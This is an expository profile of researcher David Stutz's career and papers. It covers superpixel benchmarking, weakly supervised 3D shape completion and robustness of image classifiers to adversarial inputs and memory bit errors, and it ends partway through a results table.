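# David Stutz: his career from RWTH Aachen and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics to Google DeepMind

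## Who is David Stutz, and what did he do at RWTH Aachen?

David Stutz is a German computer scientist who researches how to keep neural networks accurate when something disturbs their inputs or internal numbers, and how far their answers can be trusted. He studied at RWTH Aachen University, a technical university in western Germany, took his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken and then joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

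| When | Where | What |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to March 2014 | RS Computer | Web developer |
| September 2014 | RWTH Aachen | Bachelor's thesis on superpixels |
| 2016 | RWTH Aachen | Superpixel benchmark (journal version 2018) |
| January to September 2017 | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen | Master's thesis on completing 3D shapes |
| From October 2017 | Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Saarbrücken | Doctorate, with an internship at DeepMind |
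| 22 July 2022 | Saarland University | Defence of the doctoral thesis |
| After the doctorate | DeepMind | Full-time position |

The job dates come from *David Stutz*, a profile on CodersRank, a site that scores programmers by their code. The profile ends the Saarbrücken entry in August 2020, which cannot be the end of the doctorate. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, dated March 2022, Stutz (2022) wrote of a "four and a half year endeavor". Counting back from March 2022 gives autumn 2017, which fits the profile's starting date.

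### Some basics

Much of his later work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the correct labels for a set of pictures, the training data. Because a network can memorise these pictures, researchers measure its accuracy (the share of correct answers) on test data, which are pictures not used in training. The classifier also outputs its confidence, a probability that the label is right. Ideally, labels given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but many networks are wrong more often than that.

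A benchmark is a fixed set of data with fixed scoring rules, which lets researchers compare methods from different groups. Most of the algorithms Stutz compared in Aachen were designed by hand and had no weights to train, but they had parameters that somebody had to set. As with trained weights, researchers should choose these parameters on one set of images and score the results on another.

### Studies and early jobs

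Stutz worked as a paid programmer before university. At RS Computer he built plugins and themes for websites and online shops, according to CodersRank, and he returned for a few months in late 2016 to write a web-based work planner for a medium-sized company. His biography for *Relating Adversarial Robustness and Weight Robustness Through Flatness*, a talk from the last year of his doctorate, lists bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from RWTH Aachen and an exchange with the Georgia Institute of Technology. It also mentions RWTH's Springorum medal and internships at Microsoft, the 3D-imaging company Fyusion and the car-parts maker Hyundai MOBIS, among others.

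Alexander Hermans and Bastian Leibe of the university's Computer Vision Group supervised Stutz's bachelor's thesis, *Superpixel Segmentation using Depth Information* (2014). A superpixel is a small connected group of similar neighbouring pixels that later steps of image analysis treat as one unit. Xiaofeng Ren and Jitendra Malik introduced the name in 2003 because the pixel grid is a by-product of how cameras digitise a scene, and because a large image has too many pixels for many algorithms to handle. Even a small photograph of 481 by 321 pixels has 154,401. A program has far less work if it only has to decide which of 1,000 superpixels belong to the road and which to the sky. However, if a superpixel lies across the edge between road and sky, later steps cannot correct the mistake as long as they keep that superpixel whole.

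Depth data might help with this, because cameras such as Microsoft's Kinect record how far away each pixel is. A white cup in front of a white wall has an edge in the depth data even where the colours hardly differ. In his talk on the thesis in October 2014, Stutz concentrated on SEEDS, an existing algorithm that starts from a regular grid of blocks and moves pixels across the borders between neighbouring blocks as long as this improves a colour-based score.

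He then published a conference paper in 2015 comparing thirteen superpixel algorithms on two sets of images, one of which included depth. In *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation*, Barcelos, Belém and colleagues (2024) report his findings that depth did not necessarily improve the results and that an algorithm could score well on tracing outlines but still produce ugly superpixels. They also cite Mathieu and colleagues, who argued that two datasets were too few for an exhaustive evaluation.

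### Why a new benchmark

The larger study used five. Papers proposing a new superpixel algorithm normally include a comparison that the new algorithm wins. In *Superpixels*, Stutz, Hermans and Leibe (2016) pointed out that such papers usually left out the parameter settings or ran the algorithms on their defaults, and that different authors computed the same metric with different code. Readers therefore could not compare results across papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues made much the same complaint about differing metrics and datasets in *Superpixel segmentation*, a separate benchmark of 15 algorithms.

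The number of superpixels also distorts scores, though less obviously. Cutting an image into more pieces creates more borders, and some will land on real edges by luck, so scores tend to rise with the count. Many implementations also produce "superpixels" made of several separate patches. A user who requests 400 superpixels from such a program may really get far more, which raises the program's score.

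To address the second problem, Stutz and colleagues relabelled every connected patch as its own superpixel after each run. Where this left many tiny fragments, they merged them into larger neighbours. Seven of the implementations still produced widely varying numbers of superpixels from one image to the next.

The 28 algorithms work in very different ways. Watershed methods grow regions outward from marker points, clustering methods group pixels by colour and position, and graph methods treat pixels as a network and cut or merge it. For data, the team took five collections of photographs with human-made outlines, the "ground truth":

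- the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset, with fairly simple outdoor scenes
- the Stanford Background Dataset, with more crowded ones
- NYU Depth V2 and SUN RGB-D, both with cluttered, badly lit rooms and depth measurements
- Fashionista, with full-length pictures of fashion bloggers

The training parts held 959 images in total, and the test parts held 1,939. Each Berkeley image comes with at least five human segmentations, which do not always agree, and the team counted the algorithm's worst score against any of them.

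### How the scoring works

Boundary Recall is the share of true boundary pixels that the superpixel borders recover:

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true boundary pixels with a superpixel border nearby, and $FN$ is the number without one. For the Berkeley images, "nearby" means within one pixel in any direction. Higher scores are better, but the formula does not penalize unnecessary borders, so an algorithm that draws borders everywhere would score very well.

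Undersegmentation Error looks at the areas instead and measures how far superpixels leak from one true segment into another. Several versions exist. The benchmark uses the one by Peer Neubert and Peter Protzel:

$$\mathrm{UE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{G} \sum_{S} \min\{\mathrm{in}(S, G),\ \mathrm{out}(S, G)\}$$

$N$ is the number of pixels in the image, $G$ runs over the true segments, and $S$ runs over the superpixels. For each pair, $\mathrm{in}(S, G)$ is the number of pixels in $S$ that are inside $G$, and $\mathrm{out}(S, G)$ is the number that are outside it. The formula counts the smaller of the two, which is zero if the pair does not overlap.

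For example, a 100-pixel image might contain a superpixel of 20 pixels, with 16 in segment A and 4 in segment B. The smaller part is the 4 pixels outside the segment for A and the 4 pixels inside it for B, so this superpixel adds (4 + 4)/100 = 0.08 to the error. The original definition, by Levinshtein and colleagues, would have counted all 16 pixels outside B toward segment B's error, although the superpixel overlaps B by only 4 pixels. Critics had called that unfair to superpixels with small overlaps, and Stutz and colleagues found that the two versions do not correlate.

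A third metric, Explained Variation, does not require human outlines. It measures how much of the image's colour variation remains after replacing each superpixel with its average colour.

To set the parameters, the team searched a grid of values on the training images for the lowest sum of (1 − Rec) and UE. They did this at 400, 1,200 and 3,600 superpixels and interpolated in between. They added the two terms because, when they multiplied them, an algorithm could score well by pushing (1 − Rec) towards zero even if UE stayed high.

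The results still depended on the number of superpixels, so a comparison of algorithms at 400 superpixels may not hold at 4,000. The team therefore plotted 1 − Rec against the number of superpixels, from 200 to 5,200, and used the area under the curve as a single score, the Average Miss Rate. The area under the corresponding UE curve gives the Average Undersegmentation Error. Lower is better for both.

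### What they found

The ranking adds the two averages on each dataset, orders the algorithms by the sum and then averages the ranks. The top seven were:

| Algorithm | Approach | Average Miss Rate | Average Undersegmentation Error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETPS | energy optimisation | 2.05 | 6.07 | 1.0 |
| SEEDS | energy optimisation | 1.57 | 7.98 | 3.8 |
| ERS | graph | 3.38 | 6.28 | 3.8 |
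| CRS | energy optimisation | 4.16 | 6.29 | 4.8 |
| EAMS | density | 4.18 | 6.77 | 5.4 |
| ERGC | contour evolution | 4.55 | 6.34 | 5.8 |
| SLIC | clustering | 4.91 | 6.50 | 6.2 |

Stutz and colleagues recommended all of these except EAMS, which gives the user no direct control over the number of superpixels. The next algorithms on the list have an average rank of 9.2, so the cut-off does not look arbitrary.

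ETPS came first on all five datasets, and that result seems solid. The ranks below it depend more on the scoring rule. SEEDS, the algorithm from the bachelor's thesis, shares second place because it misses few boundaries, but 22 of the other 27 algorithms have lower average leakage. ERS or CRS would probably suit someone who needs superpixels that stay inside objects better than SEEDS would, despite the ranking.

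Several algorithms let the user make superpixels rounder and more compact, but this usually lowered Boundary Recall, and tuning for the two main metrics favored less compact ones. CRS, SEEDS and ETPS traced outlines very well, but their superpixels were highly irregular.

The team measured runtime on a single processor thread of an ordinary desktop computer, without a graphics chip. Two watershed methods needed less than 10 milliseconds per image. Others could run faster with a small loss of quality. Cutting ETPS from 25 rounds of refinement to one reduced its time from 680 to 58 milliseconds and left both metrics almost unchanged. SEEDS went from 920 to 220 milliseconds, but its Boundary Recall dropped abruptly with fewer than five rounds. The team's own rewrite of SEEDS ran much faster than the original and scored slightly better, which they attributed to better connectivity.

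To test robustness, they damaged the Berkeley images and set the algorithms to produce about 400 superpixels. Randomly turning up to 16% of the pixels black or white made most algorithms only slightly worse. Quick Shift improved under this noise, but only because it produced many more superpixels. Blurring did more harm, plausibly because it removes edges the algorithms use. Rotating, shifting or scaling the images made no difference, though the paper doesn't include the figures.

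In the benchmark, Stutz and colleagues also returned to the question of his bachelor's thesis. DASP groups pixels by colour, position and depth, while SLIC uses only colour and position. DASP did not clearly outperform SLIC on the indoor images, which is evidence against DASP's way of using depth but not against using depth in general. Stutz and colleagues noted that another depth-based variant of SLIC had done better in other researchers' experiments. They also noted that they had scored all the results in the 2D image, where a better fit to 3D surfaces may not be visible.

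They acknowledged other limits. All the images were everyday photographs, so the comparison did not cover medical imaging, a common use of superpixels. The images were small even by the standards of 2016. Three programs ran out of memory on SUN RGB-D, and the two that require depth data could only run on the indoor sets, so some average ranks are based on fewer datasets than others. With 28 algorithms and only five datasets, the team could not use statistical tests to check whether the differences in rank were due to chance.

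### What has changed since

Stutz, Hermans and Leibe released the code and data, and in the documentation, *Superpixel Benchmark*, they invited other researchers to submit new algorithms "to keep the benchmark alive". Barcelos and colleagues, who call the earlier reviews and evaluations outdated, sort 59 methods into a new taxonomy and test 23 of them, along with a plain grid as a baseline. They include the six methods that Stutz's team had recommended as established methods to compare with 17 newer ones, and they ran the code from the Aachen benchmark for three of the six (SEEDS, CRS and ERGC). Four of the newer methods produce superpixels with a neural network, an approach absent from the 2016 list.

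The two studies disagree on how to set parameters. Barcelos and colleagues kept the settings recommended by each method's inventors, arguing that new tuning might perform worse and that tuning for every dataset hides how well a method handles unfamiliar images. That argument is fair for someone who wants to use an algorithm with its default settings. The Aachen procedure suits a user who has suitable labelled images and time to tune, and it prevents an algorithm from losing only because its defaults suit other images. The requested number of superpixels also differs, from 25 to 1,000 in the newer study and from 200 to 5,200 in the older one, so the scores of the six shared algorithms are not directly comparable between the two benchmarks.

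## What did he and Andreas Geiger contribute to 3D shape completion?

After the superpixel benchmark, Stutz moved from 2D images to 3D data. He wrote his 2017 master's thesis in Andreas Geiger's Autonomous Vision group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Geiger had co-created KITTI, a widely used dataset recorded from a car fitted with cameras and a laser scanner.

The thesis won the MINT Award IT in 2018 (MINT is the German counterpart of STEM) and led to two papers. *Learning 3D Shape Completion from Laser Scan Data with Weak Supervision* (Stutz and Geiger, 2018) presented the first version of their method at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. They then improved the method and its tests for a journal article, *Learning 3D Shape Completion under Weak Supervision* (Stutz and Geiger, 2018), which the *International Journal of Computer Vision* printed in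 2020. Stutz says he ran all the experiments for the article and was its main writer. By then he had moved to Saarbrücken, and the work became the first part of his doctoral thesis, the rest of which is about robustness and uncertainty.

### The problem

A self-driving car's laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to whatever its beams hit, which gives a set of 3D points. If it scans a parked car, its beams only hit the sides facing the scanner, so the points usually leave out the back and the bottom. Some beams also pass through windows or fail to return from shiny surfaces. 3D shape completion means predicting an object's full shape from these partial, noisy points, for example to help the self-driving car plan its path.

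One existing approach fitted a shape model to each scan. Engelmann, Stückler and Leibe did this in *Joint Object Pose Estimation and Shape Reconstruction in Urban Street Scenes* (2016) at RWTH Aachen, in the group where Stutz had written his bachelor's thesis. Their model describes a car's shape with a few numbers, and a program adjusts these numbers until the shape matches the measurements. This works on real scans, but the program has to repeat the adjustment for every car.

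The alternative was to train a neural network to complete shapes directly, as Dai, Qi and Niessner (2017) did with 3D-EPN in *Shape Completion Using 3D-Encoder-Predictor CNNs and Shape Synthesis*. 3D-EPN is fast once trained, but training requires the correct complete shape for every partial scan. Real street scans don't come with complete shapes, and even merging scans from several viewpoints leaves gaps. Researchers therefore mostly trained these networks on simulated scans of computer-designed objects.

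Stutz and Geiger wanted a network that could learn from real scans without the complete shapes of the scanned objects. Their method needs the scans, the object's category (such as "car") and a separate collection of complete reference shapes from that category. The reference shapes don't have to match the scanned objects. This is a form of weak supervision, or training with incomplete labels that are easy to obtain.

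### Turning shapes and scans into grids

The method divides the box around an object into small cubes called voxels. At the lowest resolution for cars, the grid has 24 × 54 × 24 voxels, or 31,104 in total. The network represents a shape in two ways:

- An **occupancy grid** stores 1 for each voxel on or inside the object's surface and 0 for every other voxel.
- A **signed distance function** stores the distance from each voxel's centre to the surface, with a minus sign inside the object.

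Distances locate the surface more precisely than an occupancy grid does. If two neighbouring voxel centres have values of −0.3 and +0.7, the surface is about 30% of the way from the first to the second. The occupancy grid would only show that the surface is nearby.

A scan becomes a grid of voxels. Each voxel is occupied if it contains a laser point, free if a beam crossed it on its way to a point, and unobserved otherwise. In the KITTI scans, about 93% of voxels were unobserved at this resolution.

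### How the method works

Stutz and Geiger called their method amortized maximum likelihood (AML). It has three training steps, described here as in the journal version.

Stutz and Geiger first trained a denoising variational auto-encoder on the reference shapes to learn what plausible shapes look like. One network, the encoder, compresses a shape into a code of ten numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the shape from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so codes near zero should decode into plausible shapes. "Denoising" means that the encoder receives a shape with added noise and the decoder has to reproduce the clean one. They found that adding noise reduced the number of unreasonable shapes the decoder could produce.

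**2. Freeze the decoder.** Its weights no longer change. Completing a scan $x$ now amounts to finding a code $z$ that decodes into a shape matching the scan. The loss, which should be as low as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\sum_{i\ \text{observed}} \ln p(y_i = x_i \mid z) \;-\; \ln p(z)$$

Here $x_i$ is the scan's value for voxel $i$, and $p(y_i = x_i \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoded shape assigns to that value. The second term penalizes unlikely codes, which tend to produce odd shapes.

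Suppose a scan has two observed voxels, one occupied and one free, and the decoder gives them occupancy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The free voxel then has a probability of 0.8 of being free, so the first term is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 ≈ 0.33. If the decoder had given the free voxel an occupancy probability of 0.9, that voxel alone would have contributed −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Unobserved voxels add nothing to this term, whatever the decoder predicts. The decoder fills them in based on the reference shapes.

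**3. Train a new encoder on the scans.** One could search for the best code separately for every scan, but this took up to 75 seconds per object. Stutz and Geiger instead trained a second encoder to predict a good code directly. "Amortized" refers to this: the expensive search happens once, during training, and every later scan benefits. The new encoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{observed}} \ln p(y_i = x_i \mid z)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

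The encoder, with weights $w$, outputs a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over that distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q(z \mid x)$ is from the standard normal distribution, and $\lambda$ sets how much this divergence counts.

To complete a new shape, the program runs the scan through the new encoder and the frozen decoder once.

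In the conference version, the encoder predicted a single code. When few voxels were observed, the penalty on unlikely codes outweighed the match with the scan, so the codes moved towards zero and the predicted shapes became too similar. The journal version predicted a distribution instead to address this. Its pictures show more detail, but the average errors hardly changed.

Real scans needed two further adjustments. A beam that passes through a car's windows marks voxels inside the car as free, although the reference shapes are solid. Stutz and Geiger therefore gave such observations less weight. If a voxel is occupied in 95 of 100 reference cars, an observation that it is free gets only 5% of the usual weight. The second adjustment was needed because the program predicts distances, while the scan grids only record whether a voxel is occupied or free. The program converts each predicted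 distance into the probability that the true distance is zero or negative, meaning that the voxel is occupied.

### Results on cars

For tests with known answers, Stutz and Geiger picked 220 car models from ShapeNet, a large collection of computer-designed 3D objects. They used 100 as reference shapes, 100 to simulate training scans and 20 for testing. They made an easier "clean" set of scans and a "noisy" one with fewer points and simulated measurement errors.

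The table shows the results at the lowest resolution. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of voxels occupied in both the prediction and the true shape, divided by the number occupied in at least one of them, so 1 is perfect. Surface error is the average distance from the predicted surface to the true one, in voxel lengths. For KITTI, the error is the average distance from measured points to the predicted surface.

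| Method | IoU, clean / noisy | Surface error, clean / noisy | KITTI error | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-EPN, fully supervised | 0.872 / 0.836 | 0.321 / 0.391 | 12.8 cm | up to 2 ms |
| Simpler network, fully supervised | 0.841 / 0.833 | 0.409 / 0.407 | 9.1 cm | up to 2 ms |
| AML, weakly supervised | 0.779 / 0.771 | 0.549 / 0.570 | 12.0 cm | up to 2 ms |
| Separate code search for each scan | 0.756 / 0.755 | 0.637 / 0.625 | too slow to run | up to 75 s |
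| Aachen shape fitting | not applicable | 1.235 / 1.974 | 13.0 cm | 168 ms |
| Best-fitting training shape | not applicable | 0.534 / 7.551 | too slow to run | up to 38 s |

AML was less accurate than the fully supervised networks on the simulated scans, but not by much. Stutz and Geiger put its level of supervision, meaning the share of voxels with a known value during training, at under 8%, compared with 100% for the other two networks. These percentages don't include the complete reference shapes that AML also needs, so I wouldn't read them as a measure of labelling effort.

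AML also did slightly better than searching for a code separately for each scan. Its results against the other fitting methods are more mixed than the article's summary suggests. Choosing the best-fitting training shape gave a slightly lower surface error than AML on clean scans, though it failed badly on noisy ones. The Aachen method was at a disadvantage on ShapeNet because it also had to estimate each car's position and orientation, and it used a shape model built for street scenes. It also ran on an ordinary processor, while the neural networks ran on a graphics card, but its 168 milliseconds per car still adds up when a street contains many cars.

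### Did learning from real scans help?

The KITTI results matter most to the case for weak supervision, but they support different conclusions in the two papers. In the conference paper, Stutz and Geiger reported an error of about 9 to 10 cm for AML, 13.1 cm for the Aachen method and 17.6 cm for their fully supervised network. They concluded that the supervised network had failed to generalize from simulated to real scans and that AML had benefited from training on real ones.

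In the journal version, the supervised network improved to 9.1 cm and beat AML at the lowest resolution. At the highest resolution, 3D-EPN reached 6.6 cm, AML 7.8 cm and the simpler supervised network 9.1 cm. Stutz and Geiger attributed the strong supervised results partly to their effort to simulate KITTI's measurement errors. If that is right, AML's main advantage on real scans is avoiding this effort rather than being more accurate.

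The KITTI measurements are also fairly weak evidence either way. No complete shapes exist for these cars, so the team merged points from up to ten frames each before and after the scan, but the merged points rarely cover a whole car. The error measures only the distance from these points to the predicted shape, so a method isn't penalized for adding surfaces where there are no points.

### Furniture and very small datasets

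In the journal article, Stutz and Geiger also tested AML on ModelNet10, which contains ten types of household objects, such as chairs, desks and bathtubs. AML's IoU for chairs was 0.373, against 0.610 for the fully supervised 3D-EPN. Stutz and Geiger called the gap to full supervision on ModelNet "surprisingly small". That description fits the share of wrong voxels (3.3% against 1.9%) better than the IoU. Chairs have thin legs and fill little of the grid, so a method can get most voxels right and still miss much of the chair.

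In another test, they trained one model on all ten object types without labeling the scans by type. AML reached an IoU of 0.509, compared with 0.646 for 3D-EPN, and often produced an object of the correct type. The type label is therefore not strictly necessary, as long as the reference shapes include the right type of object.

Finally, they tried their method on scans of real chairs and tables from a Kinect depth camera, with only 30 training scans for each type. They judged these results by eye. The tables looked reasonable, but the predicted chairs fit the measurements less well. One likely reason is that the reference shapes have to be seen from the same angles as the scanned objects, and the team had to guess the camera's path.

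### Limits and later methods

On KITTI, AML relied on human-drawn 3D boxes for each car's position and orientation. A self-driving car would have to detect these boxes itself, and Stutz and Geiger chose not to test the effect of detection errors. As future work, they suggested estimating an object's position and shape together. AML also performed poorly on objects unlike its reference shapes, such as designer chairs.

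Thin structures were difficult for both AML and 3D-EPN at every resolution. Finer grids require more computation, because doubling the resolution in each direction multiplies the number of voxels by eight, and they leave a larger share of voxels unobserved. On the noisy car scans, surface error, measured in the same units, rose from 0.570 at the lowest resolution to 1.400 at the highest for AML, and from 0.391 to 1.559 for 3D-EPN.

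By 2022, implicit functions had become "extremely popular" for representing shapes, as Stutz wrote in his doctoral thesis. A network takes the coordinates of any point in space and predicts, for example, the point's distance to the surface, instead of filling a fixed grid. A program can then query as many points as the desired level of detail requires. Stutz saw his own use of signed distances as an early precursor of this approach, and noted that AML could work with other shape representations if one adapted the loss.

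## What did his doctorate find about the robustness of neural networks?

After his work on shape completion, Stutz spent most of his four and a half years in Saarbrücken on the problem that neural networks can score well on ordinary test data but still fail when something disturbs their inputs or weights.

Bernt Schiele of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics was Stutz's main supervisor, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen was his second. In his acknowledgements, Stutz credits Schiele with letting him choose his own questions and teaching him to judge whether a result is relevant, new and significant. He remembers "many heated debates" with Hein about how to set up and evaluate experiments, which he says always improved the research. He visited the machine learning group in Tübingen in early 2020. Saarland University awarded him a Dr.-Ing., a doctorate in engineering. Schiele,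 Hein, M. Pawan Kumar and Mario Fritz reviewed the thesis.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers cap the change at a limit, ε. Stutz mostly used the L∞ norm to measure the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 3% of the full range, which is hard to see.

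The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from a small random change, calculates how the network's loss responds to each pixel, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. If the change exceeds ε, the attack trims it back. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

Adversarial training runs this attack during training and teaches the network the correct labels for the altered images:

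$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta; w),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the most harmful change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with label $y$, and the outer part adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the resulting loss. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, one normally trained network in the thesis got 8.3% of unaltered test images wrong and all of them wrong under attack. Adversarial training on a mix of unaltered and altered images cut the error under attack to 62.7% but doubled the error on unaltered images to 16.6%.

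### Do robustness and accuracy conflict?

Some researchers had argued that this loss of accuracy was unavoidable. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, a CVPR 2019 paper, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this idea by examining where adversarial examples lie relative to real data.

A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and most combinations of values look like static. Pictures of a handwritten 5 differ in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke width. They form a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pictures.

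For most datasets nobody knows exactly where this surface is, so the team generated a dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing. For any adversarial example, they could then search for the closest image their generator could produce. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, though there they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

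They also built attacks that stay on the manifold by changing the generator's settings instead of the pixels. These attacks changed the images in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Networks trained on more data made fewer mistakes on these images, as they did on ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues concluded that such failures are ordinary test errors.

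To test whether accuracy conflicts with robustness, they trained the same networks on 250 to 40,000 images. More data made the networks more accurate without making them easier to attack. On the artificial letters, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. The team's explanation was that the attacks leave the manifold, so the network has to learn what look like random noise patterns in addition to its actual task.

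They also criticised the earlier evidence for a conflict between robustness and accuracy. One theoretical argument let the attacker change an input so much that its correct label changed too, and one experiment compared networks with different designs. Their own result is limited to a fixed design and training method, and the data that closed the gap came from a generator that could make unlimited letters. Someone with a fixed set of medical images would still lose accuracy.

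### Why adversarial training overfits

Adversarial training has another weakness, called robust overfitting. After a while, the network gets worse at resisting attacks on test images, even though it keeps improving on its training images. In a standard run on CIFAR-10, the final error under attack was 10.7% on training images and 62.8% on test images. Stopping training early lowered the test error to 54.6%.

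Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss. Training moves the weights towards a low point, or minimum, of the loss on the training images. The minimum for test images is usually in a slightly different place. If the loss is flat around the training minimum, this difference has little effect on the test loss, but if the minimum is sharp, the test loss can be much higher.

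They measured sharpness by adding random disturbances $\nu$ to the weights and recording how much the loss under attack rises on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta; w+\nu), y\big)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta; w), y\big)$$

The size of the disturbance depends on the size of the weights in each layer. This matters because rescaling a network's weights can leave its predictions unchanged. When the team rescaled a network in this way, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a common measure of curvature, changed from 1,990 to 505 in one case and to 7,936 in another, even though the network remained equally robust.

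The table shows some of the training methods they compared. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Final error under attack | Sharpness | Error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment (more varied training images) | 54.0% | 0.49 | 53.5% |
| AT-AWP (also disturbs the weights) | 54.3% | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Entropy-SGD (seeks flat minima) | 58.6% | 0.28 | 56.9% |
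| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 1.28 | 53.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 54.6% |

Across all their models, the correlation between sharpness and the loss under attack was 0.85 when they measured sharpness with random disturbances of the weights, but only 0.54 when they used the most harmful disturbance.

The thesis abstract goes further and says that sharp minima cause robust overfitting. Methods designed to find flat minima did improve robustness, which gives this claim some support. But these methods also keep the network from fitting its training images too closely, and that alone could explain the improvement. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum in the table but was still less robust than three of the other methods. Early stopping also removes most of the differences between methods, although extra data keeps a clear advantage. The work is therefore more useful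 for understanding overfitting than for choosing a training method.

### Saving energy with unreliable memory

Disturbed weights are also a practical problem in accelerators, chips built to run neural networks efficiently. Reading weights from memory uses much of an accelerator's energy, and lowering the memory's voltage saves some of it. But below a certain voltage, stored bits start to flip, and the error rate grows exponentially as the voltage drops further.

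If 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit memory words contain at least two errors, which common error-correcting codes can't repair. Other researchers had measured the faulty bits of a particular chip and trained a network to tolerate them, but such a network did not work well on other chips or at other voltages.

Stutz worked on this with Nandhini Chandramoorthy of IBM. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, a paper for the MLSys conference in 2021, combined three changes that need no new hardware:

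- **Robust quantization.** Accelerators store each weight as a small whole number. The team found that details of this conversion, such as rounding properly instead of cutting off decimals, hardly affect accuracy but make a large difference once bits flip.
- **Weight clipping.** With 8-bit weights between −1 and 1, flipping the most important bit changes a weight by about 1, and flipping the least important one changes it by about 0.008. Keeping all weights between −0.1 and 0.1 makes both errors ten times smaller. They remain just as large relative to the biggest weight, though. The team's explanation for the benefit is that a network with only small weights has to spread its decision over many of them, so it depends less on any single one.
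- **Random bit error training.** At each training step, the program flips random bits, measures the loss of the damaged network and uses it to update the undamaged weights. The errors are different every time, so the network can't adapt to one chip's pattern.

On CIFAR-10, this saved about 20% of the energy and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with a normally trained 8-bit network. Savings of about 30% lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 points, even with 4-bit weights. The team calculated these savings from the energy per memory access, so the saving for a whole device would be smaller. They also tested the networks on error patterns measured on real chips, including one where the errors clustered in columns, and the networks remained robust.

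An attacker might also flip bits deliberately, for example by tampering with the voltage. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), an extended version by the same four authors, introduced an attack that looks for the most damaging bits and a defence that uses this attack in training.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of attack used in training. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, published at ICML in 2020, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suspected that this happens because the network learns to be highly confident about altered images but has no sensible way to extend that confidence to larger or different changes. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to be unsure about such images, so that a program can reject low-confidence inputs.

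During training, the program leaves half the images in each batch unaltered. For the other half, it searches for the change within ε that makes the network most confident in a wrong class. It then calculates a weight for the true class:

$$\lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty / \epsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

The network's target mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes:

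$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{one\_hot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

Here, $\text{one\_hot}(y)$ assigns a probability of 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. The parameter $\rho$, which the team set to 10, controls how quickly the target becomes uniform.

Suppose there are ten classes and the change is one tenth of ε. The weight is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the target confidence is 0.35 + 0.65/10 ≈ 0.41 for the true class and about 0.07 for each of the others. At half of ε, the weight is only 0.001, so the target is almost uniform. This is meant to keep the network unsure about changes larger than ε, which its training did not include.

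After training, the team set the confidence threshold so that the program rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. They chose it without looking at any adversarial examples.

A small example shows why this could also help accuracy. Suppose a dataset has only two images, exactly ε apart and from different classes, and the first makes up 30% of the data. Adversarial training teaches the network both labels at both points, so the best it can do is always choose the more common class, for an error of 30%. CCAT trains the network to give equal probability to every class at distance ε, so the training targets no longer conflict and the network can get both images right.

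### How well did it work?

The team ran seven types of attack with up to 50 random restarts and counted the most successful attempt on each image. They also adapted most of the attacks to CCAT by making them maximise confidence in a wrong class. Every method was allowed to use a confidence threshold, and the table gives the error among inputs that pass it. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. TRADES is another form of adversarial training, used here with a much larger network.

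| Attack | SVHN: standard / CCAT | CIFAR-10: standard / CCAT / TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% / 39.1% | 62.7% / 68.4% / 43.5% |
| L∞, ε = 0.06 | 88.4% / 53.1% | 93.7% / 92.4% / 81.0% |
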